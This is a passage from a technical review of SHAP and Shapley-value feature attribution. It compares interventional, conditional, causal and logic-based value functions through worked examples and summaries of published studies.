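with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1. The model is additive and the cosine averages zero over that range, so the score of $x_1$ is simply $\cos(2\pi x_1)$. At $x_1 = 1/4$ the score is 0. It would be a mistake to conclude that the model does not use $x_1$, or that $x_1$ has no effect near this input. The slope there is $-2\pi$, about −6.3, which is as steep as the curve gets. At $x_1 = 0$ the reverse holds: the score is 1, its maximum, and the slope is 0.

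A feature can score zero on one input even if the model uses it, just as ground at sea level can be steep. To find out whether a model uses a feature, Enouen and Liu recommend looking at the feature's scores over many inputs, for instance by checking whether their variance is above zero. In the example, the variance is one half.

Proponents of this view have a similar remedy for questions about small changes. A user can vary $x_j$, recalculate its score each time and measure the slope of the resulting curve. This slope equals the slope of $f$ in an additive model, but generally not in a model with interactions. In the loan model $x_1 + x_1x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$, the score of debt ($x_2$) is $x_1x_2/2$. At $(1,1)$, this score rises by 0.5 per unit of debt, while the output rises by 1, because the other half of the increase goes into the score of arrears. By completeness, adding up the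 changes in all the scores recovers the full effect, but anyone who can do that can get the same answer without attribution by running the model on the changed input.

Enouen and Liu call gradient-like tests of SHAP ill-posed because SHAP is not meant to measure local sensitivity. This is a fair defence of the method's definition, but it also implies that a single score cannot guide a small change to the input, which is most of what the critics want to establish.

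### Recovering the parts of an additive model

The height reading is best supported by the earlier formula for additive models, where each score is the feature's own function minus a constant. In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) call this recovery and prove that it holds for interventional Shapley values, even when the features depend strongly on one another. With the conditional value function, the result also requires independent features.

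Bordt and von Luxburg tested whether the software's approximations undermine this by training an additive model on a travel data set and running KernelSHAP with its default settings. For the feature they plotted, the SHAP scores lay almost exactly on the model's own curve, which was a step function.

Recovery also limits the harm a change of baseline can do. In an additive model, a new baseline shifts each feature's curve up or down by a constant without changing its shape. The earlier function $g(t) = t(4-t)$ scores 3 at $t = 3$ against a baseline of 0 and −1 against a baseline of 2, and the two curves differ by 4 at every $t$. With either baseline, a user can read the peak at $t = 2$ and the downward slope at $t = 3$ from the whole curve, but not from a single score.

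Bordt and von Luxburg do not claim that Shapley values are a suitable explanation for every function, and they are cautious about models with interactions. Shapley values split each interaction equally among its features, so individual scores do not show whether an interaction was involved. At $(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, the loan model has the same scores, 1.5 and 0.5, as the additive model $1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$. Interactions can also cancel. In $x_1x_2 - x_1x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$ with a zero baseline, $x_1$ scores $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$ although it appears in every term.

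### What users need to know, and how they read scores

Users can read the scores as a comparison only if they know, at a minimum, the baseline and the model's output there. A bank might tell an applicant, "Your risk score is 2 points higher than that of someone with no arrears and no debt. We attribute 1.5 points to your arrears and 0.5 to your debt." The applicant might still expect clearing the arrears to lower the risk score by 1.5 and clearing the debt to lower it by 0.5, when the actual reductions would be 2 and 1. So the bank would also have to explain that the attributions divide up a difference and do not predict the effect of changing one feature. With background data, it would have to describe a whole group of reference applicants, whose average output may not match the output for any of them.

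Studies with human participants give the defenders some support on how to divide credit. Lundberg and Lee reported that SHAP values agreed with human intuition better than several earlier methods did. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), 34 people recruited online saw a small decision tree for disease risk and divided the credit for one patient's risk between fever and cough. The most common answer was an equal split, which is also the split SHAP gives. But these participants saw the whole model and produced the scores themselves, while most SHAP users see only the scores and have to interpret them.

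The evidence on that task is less encouraging. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) tested 200 people on four kinds of explanation, including feature importance. It asked them what an explanation conveyed and what it left unspecified, and found that an explanation can be easy to understand and still easy to over-interpret. If a display omits the baseline, readers may fill it in for themselves. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) found that people understood SHAP explanations significantly less well for inputs close to the decision boundary, where a small change could alter the outcome. Participants also needed some justification of the SHAP values to interpret the model correctly.

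Researchers who use SHAP may also drop the comparison. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), which examines the use of these tools in business research, describes a "strength" reading in which the feature with the largest average absolute score is the most important to the model. In a linear model, that average is the size of the coefficient times the feature's average distance from its background mean. If two features have equal coefficients, the more variable one therefore counts as more important, which a reader wouldn't know from the word "strength".

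*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value that differ in how they treat absent features. The study collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, with the same display layout throughout. None of the eight versions made decisions more accurate than showing no explanation, but explanations consistently made participants more confident. Participants recorded their decision, their confidence and how clear they found the explanation, so the results don't show whether they knew what the scores were comparing.

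## The view that the axioms leave the score undetermined

The axioms don't specify the value function, so critics argue that "the Shapley value of a feature" refers to many quantities. All of them satisfy the axioms, so the uniqueness theorem gives no reason to prefer one.

Sundararajan and Najmi make this argument in the most detail. They list nine ways researchers have applied the Shapley value to models, and all but the first two concern single predictions. One early method retrains the model on every subset of the features. Others keep one model and average over the absent features, but they draw the absent values from different distributions. The papers behind several of these methods cite a uniqueness theorem, yet the methods give different scores.

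Even small differences in procedure can change the scores. Someone who uses the interventional form can draw the absent features together, as whole rows of background data, or separately, each from its own distribution. Sundararajan and Najmi compare the two for $f = x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$, with data that are half $(0,0)$ and half $(1,1)$. The average output is 0.5 with whole rows, but drops to 0.25 with separate draws because the mixed inputs $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ become as common as the real ones. The scores must add up to the output, 1, minus its average, so each feature gets 0.25 with whole rows and 0.375 with separate draws.

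Deep SHAP, a variant for neural networks, applies the Shapley value layer by layer, so its scores depend on how the program is written. For $x_1x_2x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$ with a zero baseline, the scores are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if the program multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$ first. If it multiplies $x_2$ and $x_3$ first, they are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The Shapley value applied to the whole function at once gives each feature 1/3.

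### Axioms for the model instead of the game

Sundararajan and Najmi's remedy is to state the axioms for the model $f$ rather than for the game $v$. The usual four are then too weak, because with continuous features infinitely many methods satisfy them. They therefore add two more:

- Affine scale invariance: a change in a feature's units or zero point does not change the scores. A temperature gets the same score in Celsius as in Fahrenheit.
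- Demand monotonicity: if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature's value never lowers its score.

With these additions, and under some technical conditions, the single-baseline version is the only method left. The proof turns attribution into a cost-sharing problem, in which people demand different amounts of a service and divide the bill. A change of units moves the baseline to zero and makes every input value non-negative. Adding a steep enough linear function then makes the output non-decreasing in every feature, and because of additivity, that function's scores can be subtracted at the end. Friedman and Moulin had already published the matching uniqueness theorem for cost sharing in 1999.

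Integrated Gradients has its own uniqueness theorem, which replaces demand monotonicity with proportionality. Proportionality requires the scores to be proportional to the input values when the model depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero. In the earlier example $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at $(5,1)$, Integrated Gradients meets this condition but the Shapley value does not.

Integrated Gradients violates demand monotonicity. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with a zero baseline and $x_2 = 3$, raising $x_1$ from 2 to 4 raises the output from 2 to 3 but lowers the Integrated Gradients score of $x_1$ from 2 to 0. The score falls because $x_2$ is now the smaller feature all along the line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley score of $x_1$ rises from 1 to 1.5.

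Each of the two methods is unique under its own list of axioms, so the user has to decide which list to accept. Both theorems also take the baseline as given.

### Two features that always agree

The longest dispute has been over whether to use the interventional or the conditional form. The simplest example is a model that uses only one of two identical features. Let $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in every row of the data and have mean 0, and let the input be $(1,1)$.

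Both forms give the empty coalition a value of 0, and both give $\{1\}$ and $\{1,2\}$ a value of 1. They differ only on $\{2\}$. The interventional form sets $x_2$ to 1 and draws $x_1$ from the data, so the average output is 0. The conditional form uses only rows with $x_2 = 1$, all of which also have $x_1 = 1$, so the average output is 1. Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\text{interventional: } \phi_1 = 1,\ \phi_2 = 0; \qquad \text{conditional: } \phi_1 = \phi_2 = \tfrac12 .$$

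A drawback of the interventional calculation is that it runs the model on inputs such as $(-1,1)$, which never occur. The conditional calculation stays within the data but gives half the credit to a feature that the model ignores. This does not violate the null player axiom, because the axiom applies to the game rather than the model, and in the conditional game adding $x_2$ to the empty coalition raises its value by 1.

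Other models make the same predictions on these data. Any function $a x_1 + (1-a)x_2$ has the same output as $x_1$ whenever the two features are equal.

| Model | Interventional scores at (1,1) | Conditional scores at (1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| $3x_1 - 2x_2$ | 3 and −2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

The interventional scores depend on the formula inside the model, and the conditional scores depend only on its behaviour on the data.

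The disagreement shrinks as the correlation weakens. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, works out the conditional scores for a linear model $\beta_1x_1 + \beta_2x_2$ whose features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$:

$$\phi_1 = \beta_1x_1 + \frac{\rho}{2}\,(\beta_2x_1 - \beta_1x_2) .$$

The formula for $\phi_2$ is the same with the indices swapped. For the model $f = x_1$, the unused feature $x_2$ therefore scores $\rho x_2/2$. At $(1,1)$, this score is 1/2 when the correlation $\rho$ is 1 and 0 when $\rho$ is 0.

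### The causal case for the interventional form

Janzing and colleagues argue that a score should measure what an input does to the output. A program receives $x_1$ and $x_2$ as separate numbers, and a user can set one without changing the other, however closely they are related in the world. Observing that $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected output only because it reveals that $x_1 = 1$ too, so setting $x_2$ to 1 while leaving $x_1$ alone has no effect. The interventional form computes the effect of setting a value, and it requires no causal knowledge except that the inputs determine the output.

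Janzing and colleagues tested interventional and conditional scores on linear models. In one experiment, they repeatedly picked four features at random from a data set of smartphone movement recordings and trained a model to predict one from the other three. They compared both kinds of score with a reference answer, calculated as each coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, and reported that the interventional scores came closer. But that reference answer is the interventional formula for a linear model, so the test mainly measures how far conditional scores depart from it.

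Rozenfeld goes further, claiming that the conditional form is unsound. With two features, the Shapley value averages the scores from two orders. With $x_1$ first, the scores match what a causal analysis would give if $x_1$ caused $x_2$, and with $x_2$ first, they match what it would give if $x_2$ caused $x_1$. Rozenfeld concludes that conditional scores treat every correlation as causation in both directions. This is a good objection to reading the scores causally, but a weaker one to using them to measure how much $x_2$ reveals about the prediction, which involves no causal claim.

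A more practical objection is that conditional scores can mislead an auditor. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a model that is required to ignore a feature and does ignore it. A nonzero conditional score could still convince the auditor that the model uses the feature.

They also show that the conditional form is fragile when an analyst computes it directly from a finite data set. If none of the input's values occurs in any other row, every nonempty coalition matches only the input. The first feature to join then gets the whole difference between the input's prediction and the average prediction, and the others get nothing. Averaging over orders therefore gives every feature the same score, whatever the model.

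Sundararajan and Najmi demonstrated this with a linear model that ignored seven of its ten features, trained on data from 442 diabetes patients. The conditional form gave those seven features nonzero scores, and adding a tiny amount of noise made all ten scores identical. Averaging over patients with similar values, instead of only those with exactly equal ones, prevented this extreme result, but the scores then depended on what counted as similar.

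### The case for staying on the data

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) take the opposite side in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. Their "data manifold" is the set of inputs that can realistically occur. Training does little to control what a model does outside that set, and the interventional form mixes that behaviour into the explanation of an ordinary prediction. In the table above, the scores of 3 and −2 come from the values of $3x_1 - 2x_2$ at inputs that will never occur.

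Frye and colleagues show that this can hide discrimination. They trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than \$50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when only the person's sex changed. The second model was as accurate as the first and made the same prediction for over 98.5% of the data. Averaged over many predictions, the second model's interventional score for sex was zero, while the conditional scores were similar for both models.

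Whether that zero is an error depends on what the auditor wants to know. It correctly shows that changing the entry for sex no longer affects the output, but not whether the model gives men and women different predictions through features that correlate with sex. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* cites a related attack by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real inputs but behave differently on the artificial inputs KernelSHAP creates, so that the explanations look fair.

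A second experiment by Frye and colleagues is more persuasive because the right answer doesn't depend on either formula. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features that normally moved together, but in 1% of the points the first five features broke the pattern. A detector learned to find these outliers with perfect accuracy. An explanation counted as correct if it gave those five features the five highest scores. The interventional form failed in a quarter of cases when the data had very little noise and in two thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional form failed far less often.

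This happened because the interventional calculation combined values from different rows, which broke the same pattern and created new outliers. But Frye and colleagues could compute the conditional scores from the exact distribution that generated the data. With real data, an analyst must estimate that distribution, and errors in the estimate also affect the scores.

Rozenfeld accepts that the interventional form can create impossible inputs, such as a child under 16 with a driving licence, but regards this as a practical problem of sparse data and poor extrapolation. That reply is weaker for complex models. If two models differ only on impossible inputs, we cannot tell from more real data which model's explanation is better.

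### Choosing by purpose

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right form depends on the goal. It recommends the interventional form for understanding a particular model and the conditional form for learning about the world from the data.

Their example of the first purpose is a loan model trained on Lending Club data. For each applicant, they ranked the features by score and set them to their average values one at a time, up to ten. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. Chen and colleagues explain that this follows from the formula. The model was linear in the log odds, the scale they measured, so a feature's interventional score is exactly the change produced by setting that feature to its mean. The result supports the interventional form for that change, but not for the changes an applicant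 could make.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the second purpose with gene activity in leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a Lasso model, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes because they gave some credit to genes that the model had dropped but that were correlated with genes it had kept.

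Chen and colleagues also achieved this without the conditional form. They fitted an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated features, and its interventional scores recovered the genes about as well. Tuning and fitting the model took seconds, while calculating the conditional scores took six hours. So a researcher can share credit among correlated features by changing the model instead of the value function.

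Choosing the form of score by purpose settles much of the dispute, but some purposes require both kinds of information. An auditor may want to know whether a lender's model uses sex directly and also whether its predictions vary with sex. The auditor needs a separate score for each question, because an average of the two forms would not answer either one.

### Redundant features, products and advice

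In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two forms a "catch-22". The interventional form depends on impossible inputs, and the conditional form depends on which features the analyst includes.

They support the second point by adding an exact copy of a feature. Suppose a model computes $x_Ax_B$, where the two features are independent with mean 0 and both equal 1 at the input. Each feature's conditional score is 1/2. Now add a feature $C$ that always equals $B$. The expected output is 0 until $A$ and at least one of $B$ and $C$ are known, and then it is 1. When the features are added in random order, $A$ raises the expected output to 1 unless it comes first, so it scores 2/3. $B$ and $C$ each do so only when they come second, right after $A$, so each scores 1/6.

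The model's predictions have not changed, but $A$, which was tied with $B$, now has four times its score. The combined score of $B$ and $C$ has also dropped, from 1/2 to 1/3. Two auditors could therefore rank the same model's features differently just because one listed the copy as a separate feature.

Sundararajan and Najmi report that when two models are summed, the conditional scores of the combined model do not equal the sum of the two models' scores. This happens because, in their example, the game for each smaller model includes only one feature, while the game for the combined model includes both. If the list of features and the distribution are fixed, conditional averages add up, and so do the scores.

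One reply is to use the interventional form, which gives a score of zero to a copy that the model ignores and does not change the other scores. Another is to add causal knowledge. If the analyst knows that $C$ is merely a consequence of $B$ and counts only orders in which $C$ joins last, then $C$ scores zero and the other two return to 1/2. Kumar and colleagues consider the need for such knowledge a serious limitation, but Rozenfeld considers it a strength, arguing that an analyst who states no causal assumptions makes hidden ones anyway.

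Kumar and colleagues also object to the additivity axiom, and their objection applies to every value function. Without additivity, other rules satisfy the remaining axioms, including one that gives nothing to features that never contribute and divides the total equally among the rest. In the loan model with baseline $(0,0)$, that rule would give arrears and debt 1 point each instead of 1.5 and 0.5. Kumar and colleagues argue that the sum of two games often has no natural meaning, and they quote a game theory textbook that calls additivity "mathematically convenient". Sums of models often do have a natural meaning, however. For example, a random forest's prediction is an average over its trees, and Sundararajan and Najmi want the scores to preserve this structure.

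Still, additivity gives little guidance when features interact. If the model is the product of $d$ independent features with mean 0, every coalition except the full one has value 0, so each feature scores $f(x)/d$ regardless of its own value. At $(10, 0.1)$, the product of two such features is 1 and each scores 1/2. But the slope is 0.1 in the first feature and 10 in the second, so a small change in the second has a hundred times the effect of an equal change in the first.

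The last objection is that scores can mislead people who use them to decide how to change a feature. Kumar and colleagues consider a one-feature model, $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, with $x$ normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0 and the output at $x = 1$ is 2, so a person with $x = 1$ gets a score of 2. Someone who saw this large positive score for an above-average value might try to raise $x$ further. But the output is already at its maximum, so any change to $x$ would lower it. Choosing between the interventional and conditional forms would not fix this, because they coincide when there is only one feature.

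Using someone who got a better result as the baseline would not solve the problem either. When features interact, a feature's score can still differ from the effect of changing that feature alone. Defenders can again reply that the score was never meant as advice.

### Recent criteria for a value function

Since 2023, several researchers have tried to choose the value function on principled grounds. In *Beyond Shapley Values*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) argue that the axioms govern only the last step of an attribution, which reduces the $2^d$ coalition values to $d$ scores. They consider completeness the only axiom that explanation requires, and they regard the value function as the most important choice.

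Their example is $f = x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$, where the features are standard normal with correlation $\rho$. The conditional score of $x_1$ is

$$\phi_1 = x_1 + \frac{x_1x_2}{2} + \frac{\rho}{2}\,(x_1 + x_1^2 - x_2 - x_2^2 - 1) .$$

The last term corresponds to nothing in the model's formula. To remove it, they propose a value function based on oblique projections. The conditional average is an orthogonal projection, meaning it is the function of the present features closest to the model's output. When features are correlated, it also picks up effects of the absent ones, which an oblique projection separates out. For the model $f = x_1$ with imperfectly correlated features, the orthogonal projection onto $x_2$ is $\rho x_2$ and the oblique one is 0.

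In the larger example, the scores reported for the oblique method, $x_1 + x_1x_2/2$ and $x_2 + x_1x_2/2$, match the formula term by term. The table compares the methods at $(1,0)$ with $\rho = 0.8$, where the output is 1 and the average output is 0.8.

| Value function | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 1.4 | −1.2 | 0.2 |
| Interventional | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
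| Oblique projection, as reported | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Single baseline (0,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The example counts against the conditional form, but it gives no reason to prefer oblique projections to the older alternatives. The reported scores add up to the output itself, not to its difference from the average, and they equal the single-baseline scores at every input. The interventional scores also follow the model's formula and differ from the reported ones only by a constant, $-\rho/2$ for each feature.

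The underlying theory also excludes the hardest case, that of two identical features. Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, prove that the decomposition exists and is unique under two conditions: no group of features may completely determine another, and the remaining dependence must not be too strong. Identical features $x_1$ and $x_2$ violate the first condition. They are the same function on the data, so no projection can determine which of them should get the credit.

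Another criterion is minimality, which roughly means that a decomposition includes no unnecessary terms. According to *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026), the interventional decomposition is minimal and the conditional one is not. For the model $f = x_1$ with identical features, the interventional decomposition at $(1,1)$ has a single term of 1, for $x_1$. The conditional one has a term of 1 for each feature and an interaction of −1, although the model contains no interaction. Minimality therefore favours the interventional form, but only for users who want the explanation to match the model's formula.

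A third approach uses real-world causal relations between features. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, give the example of a model that predicts salary from age, education and seniority. When education is the only feature present, the interventional form ignores the effect of education on seniority. The conditional form includes that effect but also adjusts the person's age, which education does not affect. Their value function sets education and adjusts seniority accordingly, but does not adjust age.

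*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses a similar idea to explain a model's predictions. Applied to $f = x_1$ with two identical features, it gives scores of 1 and 0 if $x_1$ causes $x_2$, and 1/2 each if $x_2$ causes $x_1$. So its scores can match either side of the dispute, depending on a causal direction that the data alone may not reveal. The version that Parafita and colleagues use requires a complete causal graph. Other proposals require the value function to reflect which features are logically relevant to the prediction.

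None of these criteria has become standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional form standard in Shapley-based explanation and leaves the alternative aside. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the SHAP algorithm for tree models, use the interventional form by default. A reader who sees only the label "SHAP value" therefore cannot tell which quantity it refers to. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist for researchers to report such assumptions along with their scores.

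## The view that scores should respect logical relevance

Xuanxiang Huang, Joao Marques-Silva and colleagues base their criterion for a value function on logic. They argue that a feature should get a nonzero score if and only if it helps to guarantee the prediction. SHAP scores can break this rule even when computed exactly, and the group concludes that these scores can mislead people who rely on them.

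### Sufficient sets and relevant features

Suppose the bank rejects every applicant whose risk score is 1 or more. The applicant in the earlier example is one month in arrears, so the score $x_1 + x_1x_2$ becomes $1 + x_2$, which is at least 1 however small the debt. The arrears alone therefore guarantee rejection, but the debt alone does not, because an applicant with the same debt and no arrears scores 0.

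The critique uses three definitions, for a model $f$ and an input $x$:

- A set of features $S$ is sufficient if every possible input $y$ that matches $x$ on those features gets the same prediction, so that $f(y) = f(x)$ whenever $y_S = x_S$.
- A minimal sufficient set, or abductive explanation, is a sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient without any one of its members.
- A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and otherwise irrelevant.

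For the rejected applicant, the only minimal sufficient set contains just the arrears, so the debt is irrelevant and paying it off would not reverse the decision. If the output is a number, the user can count two outputs as the same when they differ by at most a chosen tolerance $\delta$.

Relevance can also be defined equivalently by which changes alter the prediction. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to alter the prediction while the others stay fixed. A feature belongs to some abductive explanation exactly when it belongs to some contrastive one. An irrelevant feature therefore cannot alter the prediction alone, but a relevant one may need other features to change with it.

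### A decisive feature with a score of zero

Two binary features are enough to separate SHAP scores from relevance. Let all four inputs be equally likely, and let

$$f(1,0) = f(1,1) = 1, \qquad f(0,1) = 0, \qquad f(0,0) = 4 .$$

At the input $(1,1)$, the value $x_1 = 1$ guarantees an output of 1. The value $x_2 = 1$ guarantees nothing, since the output could still be 0. Only feature 1 is relevant. The coalition values for SHAP are averages:

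$$v(\emptyset) = 1.5, \quad v(\{1\}) = 1, \quad v(\{2\}) = 0.5, \quad v(\{1,2\}) = 1 .$$

Feature 1 lowers the average by 0.5 if it joins first and raises it by 0.5 if it joins second, so its score is 0. Feature 2 lowers the average by 1 if it joins first and changes nothing if it joins second, so its score is $-\tfrac12$. Because the features are independent, the interventional and conditional forms give the same result.

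This example belongs to a family in Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*. They set $f(0,0) = 1 - 6\alpha$ and $f(0,1) = 1 + 2\alpha$ and keep the output at 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. For every nonzero $\alpha$, the relevant feature scores 0 and the irrelevant one scores $\alpha$, which can be arbitrarily large.

Feature 1's average score is zero because it has opposite effects in two of the four comparisons, and these cancel. Against the baseline $(0,0)$, the scores for features 1 and 2 are −1 and −2. Against $(0,1)$ they are 1 and 0, and against the other two inputs both are 0. Checking the spread of the scores before relying on their average, as Merrick and Taly advise, would reveal the cancellation.

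The scores can rank the features wrongly even when the outputs aren't carefully chosen to make one score exactly 0. If $f(0,0)$ is $c$ instead of 4, the scores are $(4-c)/8$ for feature 1 and $-c/8$ for feature 2. Feature 1 scores exactly 0 only at $c = 4$, but feature 2 has the larger absolute score whenever $c > 2$.

### How often irrelevant features outrank relevant ones

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives an example in which an irrelevant feature has the largest score. Its decision tree has four binary features and outputs 1 only if $x_1 = 0$ and exactly one of the other three features is 1. At $(0,0,0,0)$ it outputs 0. Fixing features 2, 3 and 4 at 0 guarantees that output, and leaving any of them free removes the guarantee, so feature 1 is irrelevant. Yet with all inputs equally likely, feature 1 scores 0.172 and the other three score −0.120 each.

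The score is positive because the tree outputs 1 for 3 of the 16 inputs, and all three have $x_1 = 0$. Learning that $x_1 = 0$ therefore doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8. Marques-Silva and Huang object that feature 1 has no role at this input in either producing the 0 or changing it. They therefore reject the defence that the sign shows the difference between feature 1, which pushes the output towards 1, and the other features, which push it towards the actual output of 0. A user who ranks features by absolute score would also ignore the sign and put feature 1 first.

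To find out how common such cases are, they checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features at all 16 inputs, a total of 1,048,544 combinations.

| What occurred | Functions with at least one case | Cases per 100 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature had a nonzero score | 99.67% | 74.6 |
| An irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0 |
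| A relevant feature scored zero | 11.90% | 4.1 |
| An irrelevant feature had a nonzero score while a relevant one scored zero | 3.96% | 0.5 |
| An irrelevant feature had the largest absolute score of all | 1.90% | 0.16 |

A function counts toward the percentages if even one of its 16 inputs shows the problem, so the percentages overstate how often the problem would affect a single prediction. The most striking failure, the one in the decision tree, occurred in only 1,664 combinations of function and input, or about one in 630.

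Few of these functions resemble models that anyone would train. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, therefore also trained decision trees on six benchmark data sets with six to ten binary features and examined every possible input. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for between 3.1% and 59.4% of the inputs, depending on the data set, and for more than half of them in three of the six. In one data set, at least two of the three top-ranked features were irrelevant for a quarter of the inputs. No relevant feature scored exactly zero. The misranking therefore also occurs in models that were not designed to produce it, although these models were small and the test treated all inputs as equally likely, whereas in real data some inputs are usually more common than others.

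### Regression and smooth models

Létoffé and colleagues show that the same thing happens in regression models. They offer these models in response to possible objections that treating class labels as numbers is artificial, or that real models change more gradually. In one model, both features range from −0.5 to 1.5, and the output is $x_1$ whenever $x_1 \geq 0.5$. Otherwise, it is $x_2 + 1$ if $x_2 \geq 0.5$ and $x_2 - 2$ if $x_2 < 0.5$. At $(1,1)$, the value of $x_1$ fixes the output at 1, but the scores are 0 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$.

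That function still has jumps, so they also construct one that is Lipschitz continuous, which means that the output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Researchers use this property to make models robust against small, deliberate changes to an input. With both features spread evenly between 0 and 2, and with $\alpha = \tfrac12$, their function simplifies to

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \begin{cases} x_1 & x_1 \le 1,\ x_2 \le 1 \\ 3x_1 - 2 & x_1 \ge 1,\ x_2 \le 1 \\ x_1 + 14(x_1-1)(x_2-1) & x_1 \le 1,\ x_2 \ge 1 \\ x_1 + 2(x_1-1)(2-x_2) & x_1 \ge 1,\ x_2 \ge 1 . \end{cases}$$

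When $x_1 = 1$, the output is 1 for every value of $x_2$. The average output is 0.5 with no feature present, 1 with $x_1$ alone and 1.5 with $x_2$ alone, so at $(1,1)$ the scores are again 0 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$. These scores also don't reflect local responsiveness. At $(1,1)$, the output rises at a rate of 3 if $x_1$ increases and falls at a rate of 1 if $x_1$ decreases, while changing $x_2$ alone has no effect.

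Létoffé and colleagues sketch a construction for differentiable models but don't give an explicit formula. It replaces the function in narrow strips around its creases with polynomials that match its values and derivatives at the edges of the strips. The polynomials also preserve the averages, so the scores stay the same and these failures can still occur when the model is smooth.

### The reply that SHAP answers another question

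A defender of SHAP can use the definition to answer all these examples. A SHAP score is a share of the difference between the output and its average, and none of the axioms concerns guarantees. In the four-value example, the output is 1 and the average is 1.5, so the scores must sum to −0.5. Knowing that $x_2 = 1$ rules out the unusually high output of 4, which is a reason to give $x_2$ a negative score. On the contrastive reading, the scores correctly explain why the output differs from its average.

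The critics have some grounds for expecting scores to respect logical relevance. Huang and Marques-Silva quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who wrote in 2010 that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of 0. This is true if "no influence" means that the feature never changes the value of any coalition, which is the condition in the null player axiom, but not if it means logical irrelevance. In the four-value example, feature 2 is irrelevant at $(1,1)$ but changes the output from 4 to 0 when $x_1 = 0$, so the axiom does not apply to it.

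The examples therefore show that two common readings of SHAP scores are wrong. A feature with a score of zero can still be important, and the feature with the largest score may not have done the most to secure the prediction. The examples are consistent with the claim that the scores divide the difference between the prediction and the baseline according to the axioms.

The decision tree shows a drawback of that division, however. The input $(0,0,0,0)$ and the single baseline $(1,0,0,1)$ both give an output of 0, so there is no difference to explain, yet feature 1 scores ½ and feature 4 scores −½. These scores come entirely from the mixed input $(0,0,0,1)$, where the output is 1. They sum to zero, as completeness requires, but they would not help a person who asked why the two outputs differ.

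Relevance can also differ from what a user wants to know. Huang and Marques-Silva present a function that returns $x_2$ if $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3$ if $x_1 = 0$. At $(1,1,1)$ the minimal sufficient sets are $\{1,2\}$ and $\{2,3\}$, so $x_1$ is relevant, but its SHAP score is 0. They count this as a failure, but switching $x_1$ alone would leave the output at 1, so a score of 0 is more useful to someone deciding whether to change $x_1$.

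A different defence appeals to SHAP's record. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) quote Zezhen He and Yaron Shaposhnik, who acknowledge that studies have found limitations but point to discoveries in leading journals and more than 34,000 citations. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity cannot establish rigour, and they call for a reassessment of the most significant conclusions based on SHAP. The examples justify reassessing conclusions that treat the scores as evidence of what a prediction required, but they give less reason to doubt conclusions that use the scores only as comparisons with an average.

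### Corrected SHAP scores

The critics' repair keeps Shapley's formula and changes the value function. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, define

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ is sufficient for the prediction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the four-value example, $\{1\}$ and $\{1,2\}$ have value 1 and the other two coalitions have value 0, so the corrected scores are 1 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2. In the decision tree, features 2, 3 and 4 each score 1/3 and feature 1 scores 0.

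When features are added one at a time, in any order, exactly one of them makes the set sufficient. A feature's corrected score is the fraction of orders in which it is that feature. Shapley and Martin Shubik used the same calculation in 1954 to measure voting power, with voters in place of features.

The corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. An irrelevant feature never completes a sufficient set, so it contributes nothing to the score. A relevant feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set and makes a positive contribution when it is added right after the other members. No negative contributions can cancel this, because adding a feature never makes a sufficient set insufficient.

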